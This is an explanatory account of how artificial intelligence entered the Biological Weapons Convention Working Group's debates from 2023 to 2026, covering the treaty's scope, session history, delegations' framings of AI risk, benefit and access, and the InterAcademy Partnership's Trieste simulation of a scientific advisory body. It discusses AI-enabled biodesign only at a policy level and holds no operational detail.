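# How artificial intelligence entered the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group, 2023 to 2026

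## The Convention, the Working Group and AI-enabled biodesign

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, or the Convention) is the treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. Governments agreed its text in 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. In November 2026 it had 189 states parties, the countries it legally binds (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Since March 2023 the states parties have met in Geneva as a Working Group, open to all of them, to work out measures to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), but delegates have raised it as AI models have become useful for designing biological molecules and, more recently, viruses.

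Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing organisation and no legally binding procedures for verifying that states keep their obligations. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added verification started in the 1990s and broke down in 2001. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Implementation Support Unit, the UN office that acts as the convention's secretariat, had three staff. States added one post for 2023 to 2027.

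### What the ban covers

Article I bans countries from holding biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types or quantities that no peaceful purpose can justify. It uses this test, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory developing an antidote may therefore lawfully hold a small stock of a toxin that would be unlawful in a weapons programme.

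Richard Guthrie writes daily reports from BWC meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil society network. He writes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that everything relevant to the Convention is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers technologies well beyond what a layperson would call a weapon, as well as pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. Guthrie also notes that diplomats rarely mention this criterion directly, although the whole treaty rests on it.

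The ban therefore covers AI-designed agents without mentioning AI, since a computer model is just another origin. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also concludes that the use of AI does not affect whether the Convention applies. States parties had already covered the point in general terms at their Sixth Review Conference in 2006. The conference, held roughly every five years to review the Convention, declared that Article I covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered". It added that the article applies to developments in the life sciences "and in other fields of science", which presumably include computer science. The United Nations reprinted this passage for delegates in 2011.

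Diplomats call such declarations "additional understandings". They are agreed readings of an article that a Review Conference puts on record, so states don't have to amend the treaty. They would be an obvious place for a sentence on AI. According to the BWPP report of the debate at the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, some delegations wanted the text on Article I to highlight particular scientific advances, while many others thought the 2016 language already covered everything. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that the conference could not reach consensus on a Final Declaration, so the 2016 reading of Article I still stands.

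All this settles what is illegal, but it does not help a government find out whether a foreign laboratory is using a design tool for vaccines or weapons.

### Articles X and XII

Article XII provides for the Review Conferences and requires them to take account of new scientific and technological developments. The conferences have done this badly. Revill and colleagues concluded that states parties had never really reviewed science systematically and in depth at one of them. The background papers on science also drew on few contributors, with only ten states sending material in 2006. The conferences run on a five-year cycle, which is slow for a field like AI.

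Article X concerns the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. CBW Events describes it as a bargain in which countries give up biological weapons, and controls on hostile uses should still leave them access to peaceful ones. States have disagreed over the terms since at least 1991. Several Western countries restrict exports of sensitive biological materials and technologies, partly through the Australia Group, which had 43 participants in 2021. Some countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, object to those restrictions. In a paper submitted to the 2022 conference, Cuba described the US embargo as a violation of Article X.

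### The Working Group's mandate

The Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group in December 2022 to develop "specific and effective measures", possibly including legally binding ones, and to recommend them to the states parties. It gave the group seven topics:

- (a) international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- (b) scientific and technological developments
- (c) transparency, and steps that build confidence between states
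- (d) compliance and verification
- (e) the laws and other steps by which each state carries out the treaty at home
- (f) preparedness and help under Article VII, for countries that a breach of the treaty has put in danger
- (g) organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

AI fits most naturally under science and technology, but nothing stops a delegation from raising it under verification or cooperation.

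The conference also asked the group for recommendations on two new mechanisms, one to support cooperation under Article X and another, the science mechanism, to review scientific and technological developments and advise states parties on them. According to Guthrie, some delegations want the two to have equal prominence in the final package, and drafters have mirrored elements of one in the other. A government that cares mainly about Article X can therefore delay the science mechanism, which would advise on AI, even if it does not object to that advice.

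It can do so because the Working Group decides by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state party objects. Review Conferences have a rule that allows a vote after a 48-hour delay, though by 2021 they had never used it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the talks and that two, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions.

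The group has 15 working days a year for substantive work. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it missed that date. In the table, the dates of the first seven sessions come from the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), and those of the last three come from CBW Events.

| Session | Dates | Working days | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
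| 1 | 15–16 March 2023 | 2 | Organisation only; states elect Flávio Soares Damico (Brazil) as Chair |
| 2 | 7–18 August 2023 | 10 | First session on substance |
| 3 | 4–8 December 2023 | 5 | Compliance and verification among the main topics |
| 4 | 19–23 August 2024 | 5 | Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer (Brazil) takes over as Chair |
| 5 | 2–13 December 2024 | 10 | Meyer's first full session |
| 6 | 11–22 August 2025 | 10 | First "rolling text" of the report |
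| 7 | 8–12 December 2025 | 5 | First colour-coded draft |
| 8 | 9–13 February 2026 | 5 | Added at short notice to keep up momentum |
| 9 | 17–21 August 2026 | 5 | Small groups take on the remaining disputes |
| 10 | 7–11 December 2026 | 5 | Last session under the mandate |

The February 2026 session gave the group no extra time, because its five days were taken from the August session. On 7 December 2026, as the tenth session opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

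### What each kind of document is worth

A sentence about AI carries very different weight in a speech, a national paper, a draft and an agreed text.

A statement is what a delegate says in the room. It gives the position of one state, or of a group when the delegate speaks for one, and it commits nobody else. The UN publishes transcripts of some meetings but notes that automatic speech recognition produced them and that they are not official records, so exact wording taken from them needs some caution.

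A working paper is a numbered document in which one or more states set out facts, views or proposals. The symbol BWC/WG/3/WP.9, for instance, marks the ninth working paper of the third session. The UN number and letterhead do not imply that anyone other than the paper's sponsors agrees with it. In December 2023, according to Filippa Lentzos in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, Russia submitted a working paper that accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological activities in breach of the Convention, and both countries filed rebuttals as working papers in the same numbered series. Still, working papers are one of the main ways for a state to influence the content of a decision, particularly if they arrive early enough for other governments to study them.

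The 1 October 2025 version of the Chair's draft report set out what he hoped all delegations could accept. It was worded as a finished text and stated that the Working Group "recommends" a list of measures, but the group had recommended nothing by that date. The draft still had blanks for the number of sessions and participants.

Since the seventh session, the draft has been colour-coded to show how far delegations agree. Green marks passages agreed in formal session, and yellow marks those agreed only in informal consultations. Unhighlighted text is still open, and square brackets enclose proposals that some delegation has made and others have not accepted. Delegations agree to green text *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later adopt the whole report. If they don't, no state has to stand by its earlier agreement to a part. On 17 August 2026 Meyer began turning yellow paragraphs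 green, and the first one drew an objection from the floor. By the end of that session 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, but that figure overstates the progress made because the unsettled remainder included the role of consensus in the new bodies.

Adopted texts carry the most weight. Each session ends with a procedural report, which is mostly a factual record of the meeting. The final report contains the recommendations, and once the group adopts it by consensus, it goes to the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, which decides what to do with it. Even a line on AI that every state party had accepted in Geneva would remain a recommendation until then. Meyer has suggested that the group may need to identify elements that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once, since some might otherwise wait for the next one, in 2032.

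### Chatbots and biological design tools

In these debates, "AI" refers to two different technologies. General-purpose chatbots run on large language models, which learn mainly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or propose molecules, genetic sequences or organisms, and "AI-enabled biodesign" means using these tools. Kathleen Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, raises the concerns that design tools might help someone create new types of weapon and that language models might give a wider range of people the knowledge to work with dangerous pathogens.

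The Convention's support staff treat AI biological design tools and general-purpose AI systems separately. With UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, they held one online briefing on design tools, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (UNIDIR, 2025), and another on general-purpose systems, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2026). The two categories overlap somewhat. In a discussion reported by the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), experts noted that AI has no official definition, and they counted language models that analyse large amounts of biological data among the relevant tools.

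The main scientific assessment of design tools is a March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which Sundaram summarises. The Academies judged that existing or near-term tools could design biomolecules, including toxins, but that the tools of the time could not modify known pathogens or create new viruses. They knew of no datasets that would train a model to do either. They also pointed out that a design must still be physically produced, and that better software does not necessarily make production easier.

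The judgement on viruses soon became outdated. In August 2026 Meyer opened a session by citing recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The point about the physical step does not depend on how good the design software gets, though Sundaram warns that laboratory automation and AI-assisted training could also lower that barrier.

The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. Sundaram describes assessments that range from serious alarm to the finding that a chatbot added little to an ordinary internet search. In one exercise by the research organisation RAND, the models gave useful context and guidance but no detailed instructions for making a weapon. The studies she cites for this range date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The main reason to doubt that a chatbot's instructions alone would be enough to make a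 weapon is still that practical laboratory skill is hard to pass on in writing.

### Risk, benefit and access

Arguments about AI under the Convention use three framings, and a single speech may use more than one. The risk framing is that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop, or make them worse. Guterres used it on 7 December 2026 when he warned that new tools were making the destructive side of biology more accessible.

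In the benefit framing, AI is a way to protect people from disease or make the Convention work better. Sundaram lists disease surveillance, verification and developing medical countermeasures among the possible uses. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued in March 2026 that AI could improve record-keeping and raise confidence that biological research is peaceful. In August 2026, Meyer told delegates that the combination of AI and biology was "creating new security challenges" and also opening opportunities for science and medicine.

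The access framing is about who gets the technology. It covers demands that developing countries receive the models, data and training to spot outbreaks with AI themselves, while a proposal simply to use AI for that purpose belongs under benefit. SIPRI lists equitable access to digital capabilities among the choices that governments face. The old dispute over Article X underlies this issue. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge the denial of an export licence, while exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse one.

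## AI enters the science debate, up to August 2023

When the Working Group first debated science, in August 2023, delegates cited AI more often than any other advance outside biology that changes biology's risks and benefits. A few years earlier, gene editing had been the usual example of science moving faster than the treaty's meetings.

### Expert meetings, 2018 to 2021

Between the Review Conferences of 2016 and 2022, states parties discussed science at a Meeting of Experts known as MX2. Specialists could talk fairly freely there, but any conclusions had to come from the annual Meeting of States Parties, which worked by consensus and could not agree on the substance of the experts' discussions.

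In BWPP's *MX2* (2018), Guthrie listed the developments that speakers brought up on the first day of the August 2018 meeting:

- the gene-editing tool CRISPR
- gene drives, which in theory push a genetic change through a whole population over successive generations
- cheaper and more accurate work with long strands of genetic code
- metabolic engineering, which makes living cells produce substances they would not normally make

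AI is not on the list. Guthrie was summarising one day of a two-day meeting, so somebody may have mentioned AI in passing, but it was evidently not a main theme that day.

The written material had a similar focus. The United States' *Recent Advances in Gene Editing and Synthesis Technologies and their Implications* (2018), based on work by a group of experts, discusses several new biotechnologies that could be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes. Another US paper, *Approaches to Risk and Benefit Assessment for Advances in the Life Sciences* (2019), describes the components of a scientific risk assessment and the existing tools for conducting one.

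Delegates had heard about one such method in 2018 from Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who had chaired a US National Academies panel on synthetic biology. He asked how usable a technology is, how usable it would be as a weapon, what resources and expertise the people behind it have, and what could be done to limit the harm. Those questions apply equally well to software, and later arguments about chatbots were roughly about the third question, on resources and expertise.

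CRISPR was still the standard example in 2021. In BWPP's *MX2 on scientific and technological developments* (2021), a preview of that September's meeting, Guthrie pointed out that nobody had discovered CRISPR when the Review Conference met in 2011, but laboratories around the world were using it by the next review five years later. He also described concern about "convergence", meaning that biology and chemistry together were creating possibilities that neither field had alone, while controls still tended to follow the old disciplines. He did not mention AI, which would later fit that description well.

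Many governments concluded that the Convention needed a standing way to review science. In its statement to the 2021 meeting, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)*, the European Union backed a process built on "more frequent and focused assessments". But Guthrie found that most national positions lacked detail and that some states did not treat the matter as a priority.

### The 2022 conference and the March 2023 session

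The Ninth Review Conference discussed proposals for a science review in some detail, but cut most of that detail from its text in the last week. According to BWPP's *Review of scientific and technological developments* (2023), each new version of the text on science was less detailed than the one before. The paragraph that remained, paragraph 19 of the Final Document, contains little beyond the request for recommendations on a science mechanism and does not name AI or any other technology. The conference also did not specify the duties of the new post in the Implementation Support Unit, though Guthrie understood them to include science and technology.

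At the same conference, Iran called for ways to give developing countries more access to new technologies and know-how, to narrow the gap between them and developed states parties. Its argument about access covered the biosciences in general. Iran returned to it the following August in one of the papers delegates cited most.

Guthrie does not mention AI in the reports on the Working Group's organisational session in March 2023, which begin with BWPP's *The BWC Working Group* (2023). By coincidence, the new Chair, Flávio Damico, was already chairing a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, another subject in which AI matters. He did not want to run two processes at once, so Vice-Chair Camille Petit of France ran most of the March meeting.

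Delegates spent much of those two days on the agenda. Russia proposed an alternative modelled on the agenda negotiators used in 1995 for the failed verification protocol. The agenda the BWC Working Group adopted has one substantive item, number 6, on developing measures to strengthen the Convention "in all its aspects", and an item for other matters within the mandate. All seven topics fall under item 6, and AI came up in August under one of them, science and technology.

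According to Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, the group allotted eight of its 60 available days to science and technology, another two to the science mechanism, and ten to compliance and verification. The United States told the March meeting that the group should identify building blocks for a later formal negotiation. Guthrie noted that the United States would not have taken this position for much of the previous two decades.

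Outside the meeting room, AI was by then becoming a normal part of expert writing on the Convention. In May 2023 UNIDIR published *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences*, a survey by the microbiologist Connell (2023). Its very short list of abbreviations includes AI alongside CRISPR and the Convention itself, and its glossary defines the term. The survey does not represent any government's view.

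Guthrie's choice of example had also changed. In his preview of the August session, he argued that spotting a new development is only half the task, because someone must then work out its implications. He used AI as his first example and CRISPR as his second, noting that some of AI's implications were already apparent and more were likely to emerge.

### What delegations said about AI in August 2023

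The second session opened on 7 August with four days on cooperation under Article X. The timetable from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2023) then set aside 11, 14 and 15 August for scientific and technological developments and 16 August for the science mechanism.

In BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023), Guthrie wrote that delegations gave examples of advances in other disciplines that change risks and benefits in areas relevant to the Convention, and that they cited AI most often. He recorded two benefits and one risk:

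| Use of AI | Framing | What delegations said it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Benefit | Find new and cheaper routes to novel medicines |
| Outbreak detection | Benefit | Recognise patterns that point to a possible outbreak earlier than existing systems can |
| Altering pathogens | Risk | Find new and cheaper routes to making disease-causing organisms more infectious or harder to treat |

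An AI tool that searches efficiently through biological possibilities can help find a new drug or make a pathogen more dangerous, and the delegations that made this point described both uses in almost the same terms. Outbreak detection is different, because software that spots unusual patterns in health data has no equally obvious hostile use.

All three examples concern specialised tools. Guthrie's summary does not mention chatbots, but it includes two points related to the concern about untrained users. Delegations observed that many biological techniques now cost far less than they once did, and that some had come within reach of people who experiment on their own. Cheaper techniques also matter to the AI risk because they make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism.

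The risk that delegations chose was some way beyond what AI could then do. According to Sundaram's summary of the National Academies' assessment, AI tools still could not alter known pathogens 19 months later. The AI-designed viruses that Meyer cited in 2026 suggest that delegations were right about where the technology was heading. But Guthrie does not mention toxins in his account of the AI discussion, although the Academies thought AI tools could design them. He mentions them elsewhere only because the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers some of them.

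Guthrie was comparing AI only with other advances from outside the life sciences when he called it "most often cited", and he gave no count. A handful of speakers could have been enough to put AI first in that group. The session had long pauses because delegations did not fill the available time, and much of the debate was about the future science mechanism. Among other possible measures, codes of conduct for scientists were the most prominent, with many references to the Tianjin guidelines, which grew out of a Chinese and Pakistani proposal in 2018.

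Guthrie did not name the delegations that raised AI. The recording may identify them, since Damico had reminded everyone on the opening day that UN Web TV was broadcasting the meeting worldwide (BWPP, 2023). The daily report alone does not show whether the states that spoke of new medicines were the same ones that spoke of more infectious pathogens.

Access was a strong theme in the science debate as a whole, but Guthrie did not connect it with AI. He found that science's link to international cooperation drew more attention than its links to any other part of the Convention, and that many delegations wanted any science arrangement to examine benefits as well as risks. India had set out its position on access on 8 August, three days before the science debate began. In *Statement delivered by Mr. M.M. Ramchandra*, Ramchandra (2023) supported a trust fund for Article X and argued that Article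 III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, should not become a pretext for undermining cooperation. He added that transfers should go ahead only where the Convention allows the intended use. He did not mention AI, though software that could serve both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would raise the same difficulty.

### The American, British and Iranian papers

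States submitted 27 numbered working papers to the session. None of the titles mentions AI, but a paper on "advances in science and technology" could still cover it. Eight of the papers deal mainly with science or with the mechanism for reviewing it. The table describes these eight by title and shows which ones delegates cited most, according to Guthrie's reports on the two debates.

| Paper | Submitted by | Subject | Among the three most cited in |
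|---|---|---|---|
| WP.4 | United States | Advances in science, as background for discussing measures | Science debate |
| WP.8 | United Kingdom | Examples of advances relevant to a new review process | Science debate |
| WP.9 | United Kingdom | Important elements of a review process | Mechanism debate |
| WP.12 | Iran | Advances in biology and developing countries' access to them | Science debate |
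| WP.15 | Russia | Challenges from synthetic biology | Neither |
| WP.16 | Russia | A Scientific Advisory Committee | Mechanism debate |
| WP.19 | Iran | A review mechanism | Mechanism debate |
| WP.27 | Azerbaijan, for the Non-Aligned Movement and other states | Measures on scientific developments | Neither |

Guthrie did not trace the AI examples to any of these papers, so his report does not show whether the American, British or Iranian paper discussed AI. Delegates' frequent references to both AI and these papers do not establish a link between them. The titles do show that the three governments had different purposes in the science debate.

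The United States offered WP.4 as "background for discussion" of measures to strengthen the Convention. Guthrie noted on 3 August that the paper was already out, while he was still expecting papers on the subject from other states. Delegations therefore had at least a week to read it before the science debate opened.

The United Kingdom's WP.8 had a narrower purpose. Its subtitle describes the developments it covers as examples "relevant to a new structured science and technology review process", so they supported the case for creating that process. The CBW Events catalogue lists the paper as eight pages long and dates it to 7 August, the opening day. The United Kingdom had submitted WP.9, a four-page companion on how the process should work, four days earlier.

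The title of Iran's WP.12 refers to the "urgent need to maximize" the availability of biological advances to developing countries. Iran had made the same demand at the Review Conference the year before. It also submitted two papers on Article X, WP.11 and WP.21, to the same session as WP.12. Littlewood and Lentzos describe technology transfer and peaceful cooperation as Iran's dominant concern under the Convention, with sanctions as its main target. Guthrie's account does not show Iran applying this concern to AI in 2023, though a government with those priorities would have reason to ask who can obtain a new design tool as well as who might misuse it.

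Russia took a different approach to new technology in WP.15, which Littlewood and Lentzos cite as reviving older proposals for agreed definitions, lists of relevant pathogens and equipment, and limits based on quantities. Most Western states reject such quantitative limits as contrary to the general purpose criterion. AI-enabled biodesign also gives them an argument against lists, since a list cannot include an organism that has not yet been designed.

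### How a science mechanism would choose its subjects

On 16 August delegates turned to the review mechanism. Guthrie's account, BWPP's *Discussions on the possible S&T developments review mechanism* (2023), does not mention AI, but the answers to the design questions delegates argued over would determine how soon such a body could look at AI and who could prevent it.

Delegations had two basic models to choose from. A small selected panel can take up a new issue quickly and in depth, as the Scientific Advisory Board does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A body open to experts from every state party includes more countries and has closer links to their governments. Of the delegations that stated a preference in August, a considerable majority wanted a hybrid of the two. Some of them described temporary working groups that would study particular issues closely, which would suit a subject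 like AI well.

Delegations agreed less on who should choose the subjects. An open body could set its own agenda, but some delegations wanted the Meeting of States Parties or the Review Conference to decide. If only Review Conferences chose, a development that appeared just after one of them could go unstudied for five years. Where the choice needs consensus, one government can keep a subject off the list.

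Another suggestion was that the new body should conduct a general review of all the science relevant to the Convention before taking up individual topics. Guthrie remarked that this might take time. Delegations also disagreed about the range of subjects, although they told him in the corridors that this was more about avoiding overlap with the work of other international bodies than about any principle.

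Money was a smaller obstacle than in the parallel talks on Article X, where the main cost would be funding projects. But a small panel whose members paid their own expenses would favour experts from richer countries. Earlier that week, speakers from the World Health Organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and several other bodies had taken many questions about how they choose topics, appoint advisers and pay for advice.

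Many speakers also insisted that scientific advice should stay out of politics. Guthrie doubted that it could, because hard decisions under the Convention usually mix scientific questions with economic, legal and political ones. AI is a good example, because a panel assessing a design tool would soon have to consider who should be allowed to have it.

Delegates said much less about what would happen to the advice after the body gave it. Guthrie found that many of them wanted practical results but did not agree on how to get them. The day ended without concrete recommendations. Nobody tested a design for the body with AI as the topic until February 2024, when scientists simulated a meeting of such a body in Trieste for the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

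On 15 August, four facilitators, from Panama, Uganda, Belgium and North Macedonia, had circulated an informal "food for thought" paper on the mechanism as a basis for the talks. It drew on a proposal North Macedonia had made at the close of the Review Conference. After the debate, the facilitators said they would reissue it, without changes of substance, as a conference room paper, a document for use during a meeting.

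### What the procedural report recorded

National implementation took up the last two days, 17 and 18 August. Guthrie's account of them, BWPP's *National implementation discussions and adoption of the WG2 report* (2023), contains nothing on AI. Delegations called for regular review of national laws, and had recognised during the science debate that such laws need to keep up with new technology. On the final day, Russia submitted a working paper in which it questioned US and Ukrainian compliance with the Convention. Lentzos recounts that both countries rejected the paper from the floor.

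The states parties then adopted the session's report, which Guthrie described as "entirely procedural". The report did not comment on any substantive issue, so it did not mention the AI examples, either as risks or as benefits.

The longest argument over the report was about whether it should mention the facilitators' informal papers. Some delegations held that a conference room paper has no standing outside the conference room. Others wanted to preserve the papers so that later sessions could build on them, and one speaker asked why people had put so much effort into documents with no status. The delegations compromised on a paragraph noting that the facilitators had circulated two papers, one on an Article X mechanism and one on the science mechanism. The paragraph adds that their submission "does not imply agreement on the scope or content of the papers".

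## Testing expert advice on AI, late 2023 to 2024

By August 2023 most delegations that had stated a preference wanted a hybrid science mechanism, but they had not agreed who should choose its topics. Three months later a group of scientists tried out a hybrid themselves, using AI as the topic. They discussed AI in far more detail than delegates did in the official sessions between December 2023 and December 2024, where it barely came up, according to Guthrie's reports.

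### Why the organisers chose AI

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran the exercise with the US National Academies. They had planned a single meeting, but realised that it would not test the hybrid model properly. They wanted to simulate both parts of the model, a large open meeting followed by a smaller expert meeting to study the topic more closely.

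According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), AI stood out as a topic because machine learning had attracted a surge of attention and new initiatives worldwide in 2023. The organisers' account mentions no request from states parties. The organisers kept the topic broad so that the large meeting could narrow it for the small one.

Recruiting experts was harder than it would have been for a purely biological topic, because life scientists alone could not cover AI. The organisers found people through the academies, their own contacts and referrals from states parties. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality, and also looked for a balance of region, gender and career stage.

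### The online meeting of November 2023

The first meeting took place online on 14 November 2023. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Possible Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Global Biosecurity* (2023) announced two three-hour sessions that day, in the same format but timed for different parts of the world. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The meeting simulated a body open to experts from every state party, but it was invitation-only and held in English.

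The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Digital Watch, a website that tracks digital policy, published a computer-generated summary of one session under the name of an unrelated UN trade event. Digital Watch does not guarantee the summary's accuracy, so the summary is only a rough guide to the range of opinion.

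The experts disagreed about how serious the risk was. One view was that AI posed little risk to global biosecurity at that stage and that most of the fears were imaginary, because a huge gap remained between information and a physical agent. But one expert pointed out that an ordinary laptop could already predict protein sequences with toxic activity, including some that differ from known toxins, and called for regulation. Another worry was that attackers might use AI to choose the time and place of an attack, which would not require new biology.

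There was also some confusion about what the group was assessing. Under the Convention, "biosecurity" has usually meant keeping unauthorised people away from laboratories and dangerous materials. Elsewhere it now also includes disease surveillance and pandemic preparedness. Under the Convention's narrower meaning, several of the most popular benefits of AI don't count as biosecurity. One suggestion was to start from the treaty's articles and ask how AI affects verification, help for attacked countries under Article VII, or the ban on transfers in Article III.

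Two of the comments on procedure would apply to any real science mechanism. Whoever drafts the scoping paper, which sets the questions for the experts, can influence the answers. And if the annual Meeting of States Parties had to approve each temporary working group, a group proposed in January could wait until December for approval, which is a long delay for a subject like AI.

### How the Trieste simulation ran

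The second meeting took place in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) records 38 participants from 32 countries across all five UN regional groups, plus 20 online observers.

The organisers assigned the roles that a real advisory body would need. Peter McGrath of the InterAcademy Partnership was the chair, with four vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. Kayhan Azadmanesh of the Pasteur Institute of Iran and María Espona of Argentina were the rapporteurs. Jonathan Forman, from a US national laboratory, acted as "Science Advisor", and someone stood in for the Convention's Implementation Support Unit. Participants wore personal name tags to show that they were there as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries.

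The meeting began with three briefings. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg covered AI and the Convention, and noted that few countries regulated the technology. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described how South Africa uses AI to monitor pests and manage disease. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham explained what language models, biological design tools and automated laboratories could and could not do.

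After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups, and each answered the same four questions. Forman drafted a report overnight. The others reviewed and revised it the next day, then accepted a preliminary version as an accurate record. The organisers thought an established advisory board would probably need a month for this.

The four questions were how AI could help or harm biotechnology and cooperation, and how it could help or harm security. The table shows selected answers.

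| | How AI could help | How AI could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and international cooperation | Discover vaccines and medicines; share analysis with countries that have fewer resources; track transfers of materials | Hide illicit work; widen the gap between richer and poorer countries; spread distrust through disinformation |
| Security | Track outbreaks; flag suspicious purchases; summarise the annual declarations that states exchange to build confidence | Help create new agents that are hard to detect; make dangerous agents easier to obtain; expose weak points in health systems |

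The full lists contain 15 possible benefits and nine harms. Participants nevertheless observed that discussions about AI tend to drift towards the dangers.

### What the experts said about risk, benefit and access

The most specific concern was protein design. Participants considered it immediately relevant to the Convention because software that designs a protein drug might also design a toxin or a prion (an infectious protein). The experts also thought AI might help someone redesign a known pathogen to cross between species.

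They qualified these concerns by noting that someone still had to turn a digital design into something physical, and that nobody had reported an attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Protein design tools also did not yet scale up to viruses and microbes. Some participants worried that speculation about AI might distract governments from older biological threats, which could be easier to use.

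Disinformation came up under both cooperation and security. AI could help produce research papers with false data, which might support a false accusation or make a true one harder to believe. Such disinformation would not require a pathogen, and the Convention has no formal way to check such claims.

Some of the proposed benefits would help with this kind of checking. AI could screen DNA orders, support forensic investigations or spot patterns in purchases that suggest a secret programme. The general purpose criterion depends on intent, but the experts said such software would probably not reveal intent, so someone would still have to follow up. They added that it might also intrude on privacy.

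The report acknowledges that its answers on access contradict each other. One was that AI could narrow the gap between countries with different resources, and another was that it could widen it. The first came from a discussion of access to the tools that left out the money and expertise needed to run them. A poorer country that obtained a free model but lacked good data or trained staff might gain little from it.

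Participants also saw that controls on AI tools could look like limits on international cooperation, an old argument about Article X now applied to software. Some feared that too much regulation could itself damage biosecurity. Participants were similarly divided over data. Open data lets others check whether it is suitable for a model, but some data is sensitive, and people could tamper with it.

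The exercise did not try to produce recommendations. The report gives no reason, but the main purpose was to test a procedure, and only towards the end did participants discuss who the advice was for and what it might be used for. They still left some fairly concrete suggestions:

- a continuous review of AI trends, possibly as a standing agenda item for the science mechanism
- a primer for states parties on what AI tools can do with biological data, and what it takes to turn a design into something physical
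- a temporary working group with experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI

### The simulation as evidence for a permanent body

The InterAcademy Partnership concluded that the exercise was "compelling evidence" that a mechanism combining an open body with a small one is feasible and beneficial. That conclusion is too strong, because the organisers designed, ran and judged the exercise themselves.

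The Trieste meeting showed that scientists from 32 countries could discuss AI for two days and accept a common account of the discussion. An Iranian rapporteur and an American adviser worked on that account while their governments disagreed sharply about the Convention. The organisers also learned practical lessons about running such a body, including that it would need social scientists and help with visas.

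The evidence for the hybrid design is weaker. The November meeting was supposed to narrow the topic, but it covered AI and "global biosecurity", while Trieste covered AI, biosecurity and international cooperation. The Trieste groups then raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. The organisers believed that each stage contributed something distinct, but they did not run a small meeting without an open one first for comparison.

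A permanent body would also face pressures that were missing in Trieste. The organisers invited the participants, who spoke for themselves and made no recommendations. Nobody had to accept wording that might later justify export controls or new spending. If states appointed the members, a government that disliked a finding would have a reason to contest it, and possibly a member who could do so. The simulation provides very little evidence of how a report on AI would fare under those pressures.

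The International Science Council (2025), an international scientific body with its own expert group on the Convention, later argued that advice has to be timely, credible and independent. It also wanted members from a wide range of regions and a balance of men and women. The Trieste exercise did well on geographic range. Its independence is harder to judge because the InterAcademy Partnership's two reports on it name the organisers and hosts but not the funders, so readers cannot tell whether a government paid for the meetings.

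The strongest argument for a permanent body may be how quickly part of the Trieste report went out of date. The experts had expected some of AI's limits to loosen, and two and a half years later the limit concerning viruses no longer held. A standing body, unlike a one-off exercise, could have revised the assessment.

### An undelivered British statement, December 2023

The Working Group's third session opened on 4 December 2023, less than three weeks after the online meeting. Its topics were transparency, compliance and verification, and institutional arrangements. One panel dealt with the scientific and technical side of verification. BWPP's daily reports on these discussions refer to rapid advances in the life sciences but do not mention AI. The facilitators on verification asked for a process that would take "technological advancements" into account.

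The Meeting of States Parties on 11 to 13 December held no general debate that year, because Russia objected to the programme of work and the rules of procedure and the meeting could adopt neither. The debate would have been a natural place to raise AI, since governments can use it to speak about anything within the Convention's remit. States submitted 49 working papers, many of them copies of speeches they had intended to give.

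One of these was the national statement that the United Kingdom (2023) submitted on 13 December as BWC/MSP/2023/WP.8. (The British WP.8 of August 2023 belongs to a different series of papers.) The United Kingdom lists "advancing technologies" with Covid-19, globalisation and climate change as causes of changing biological risks, and attributes this point to many delegations in the Working Group. It asks states and the Convention to adapt and step up their efforts in 2024.

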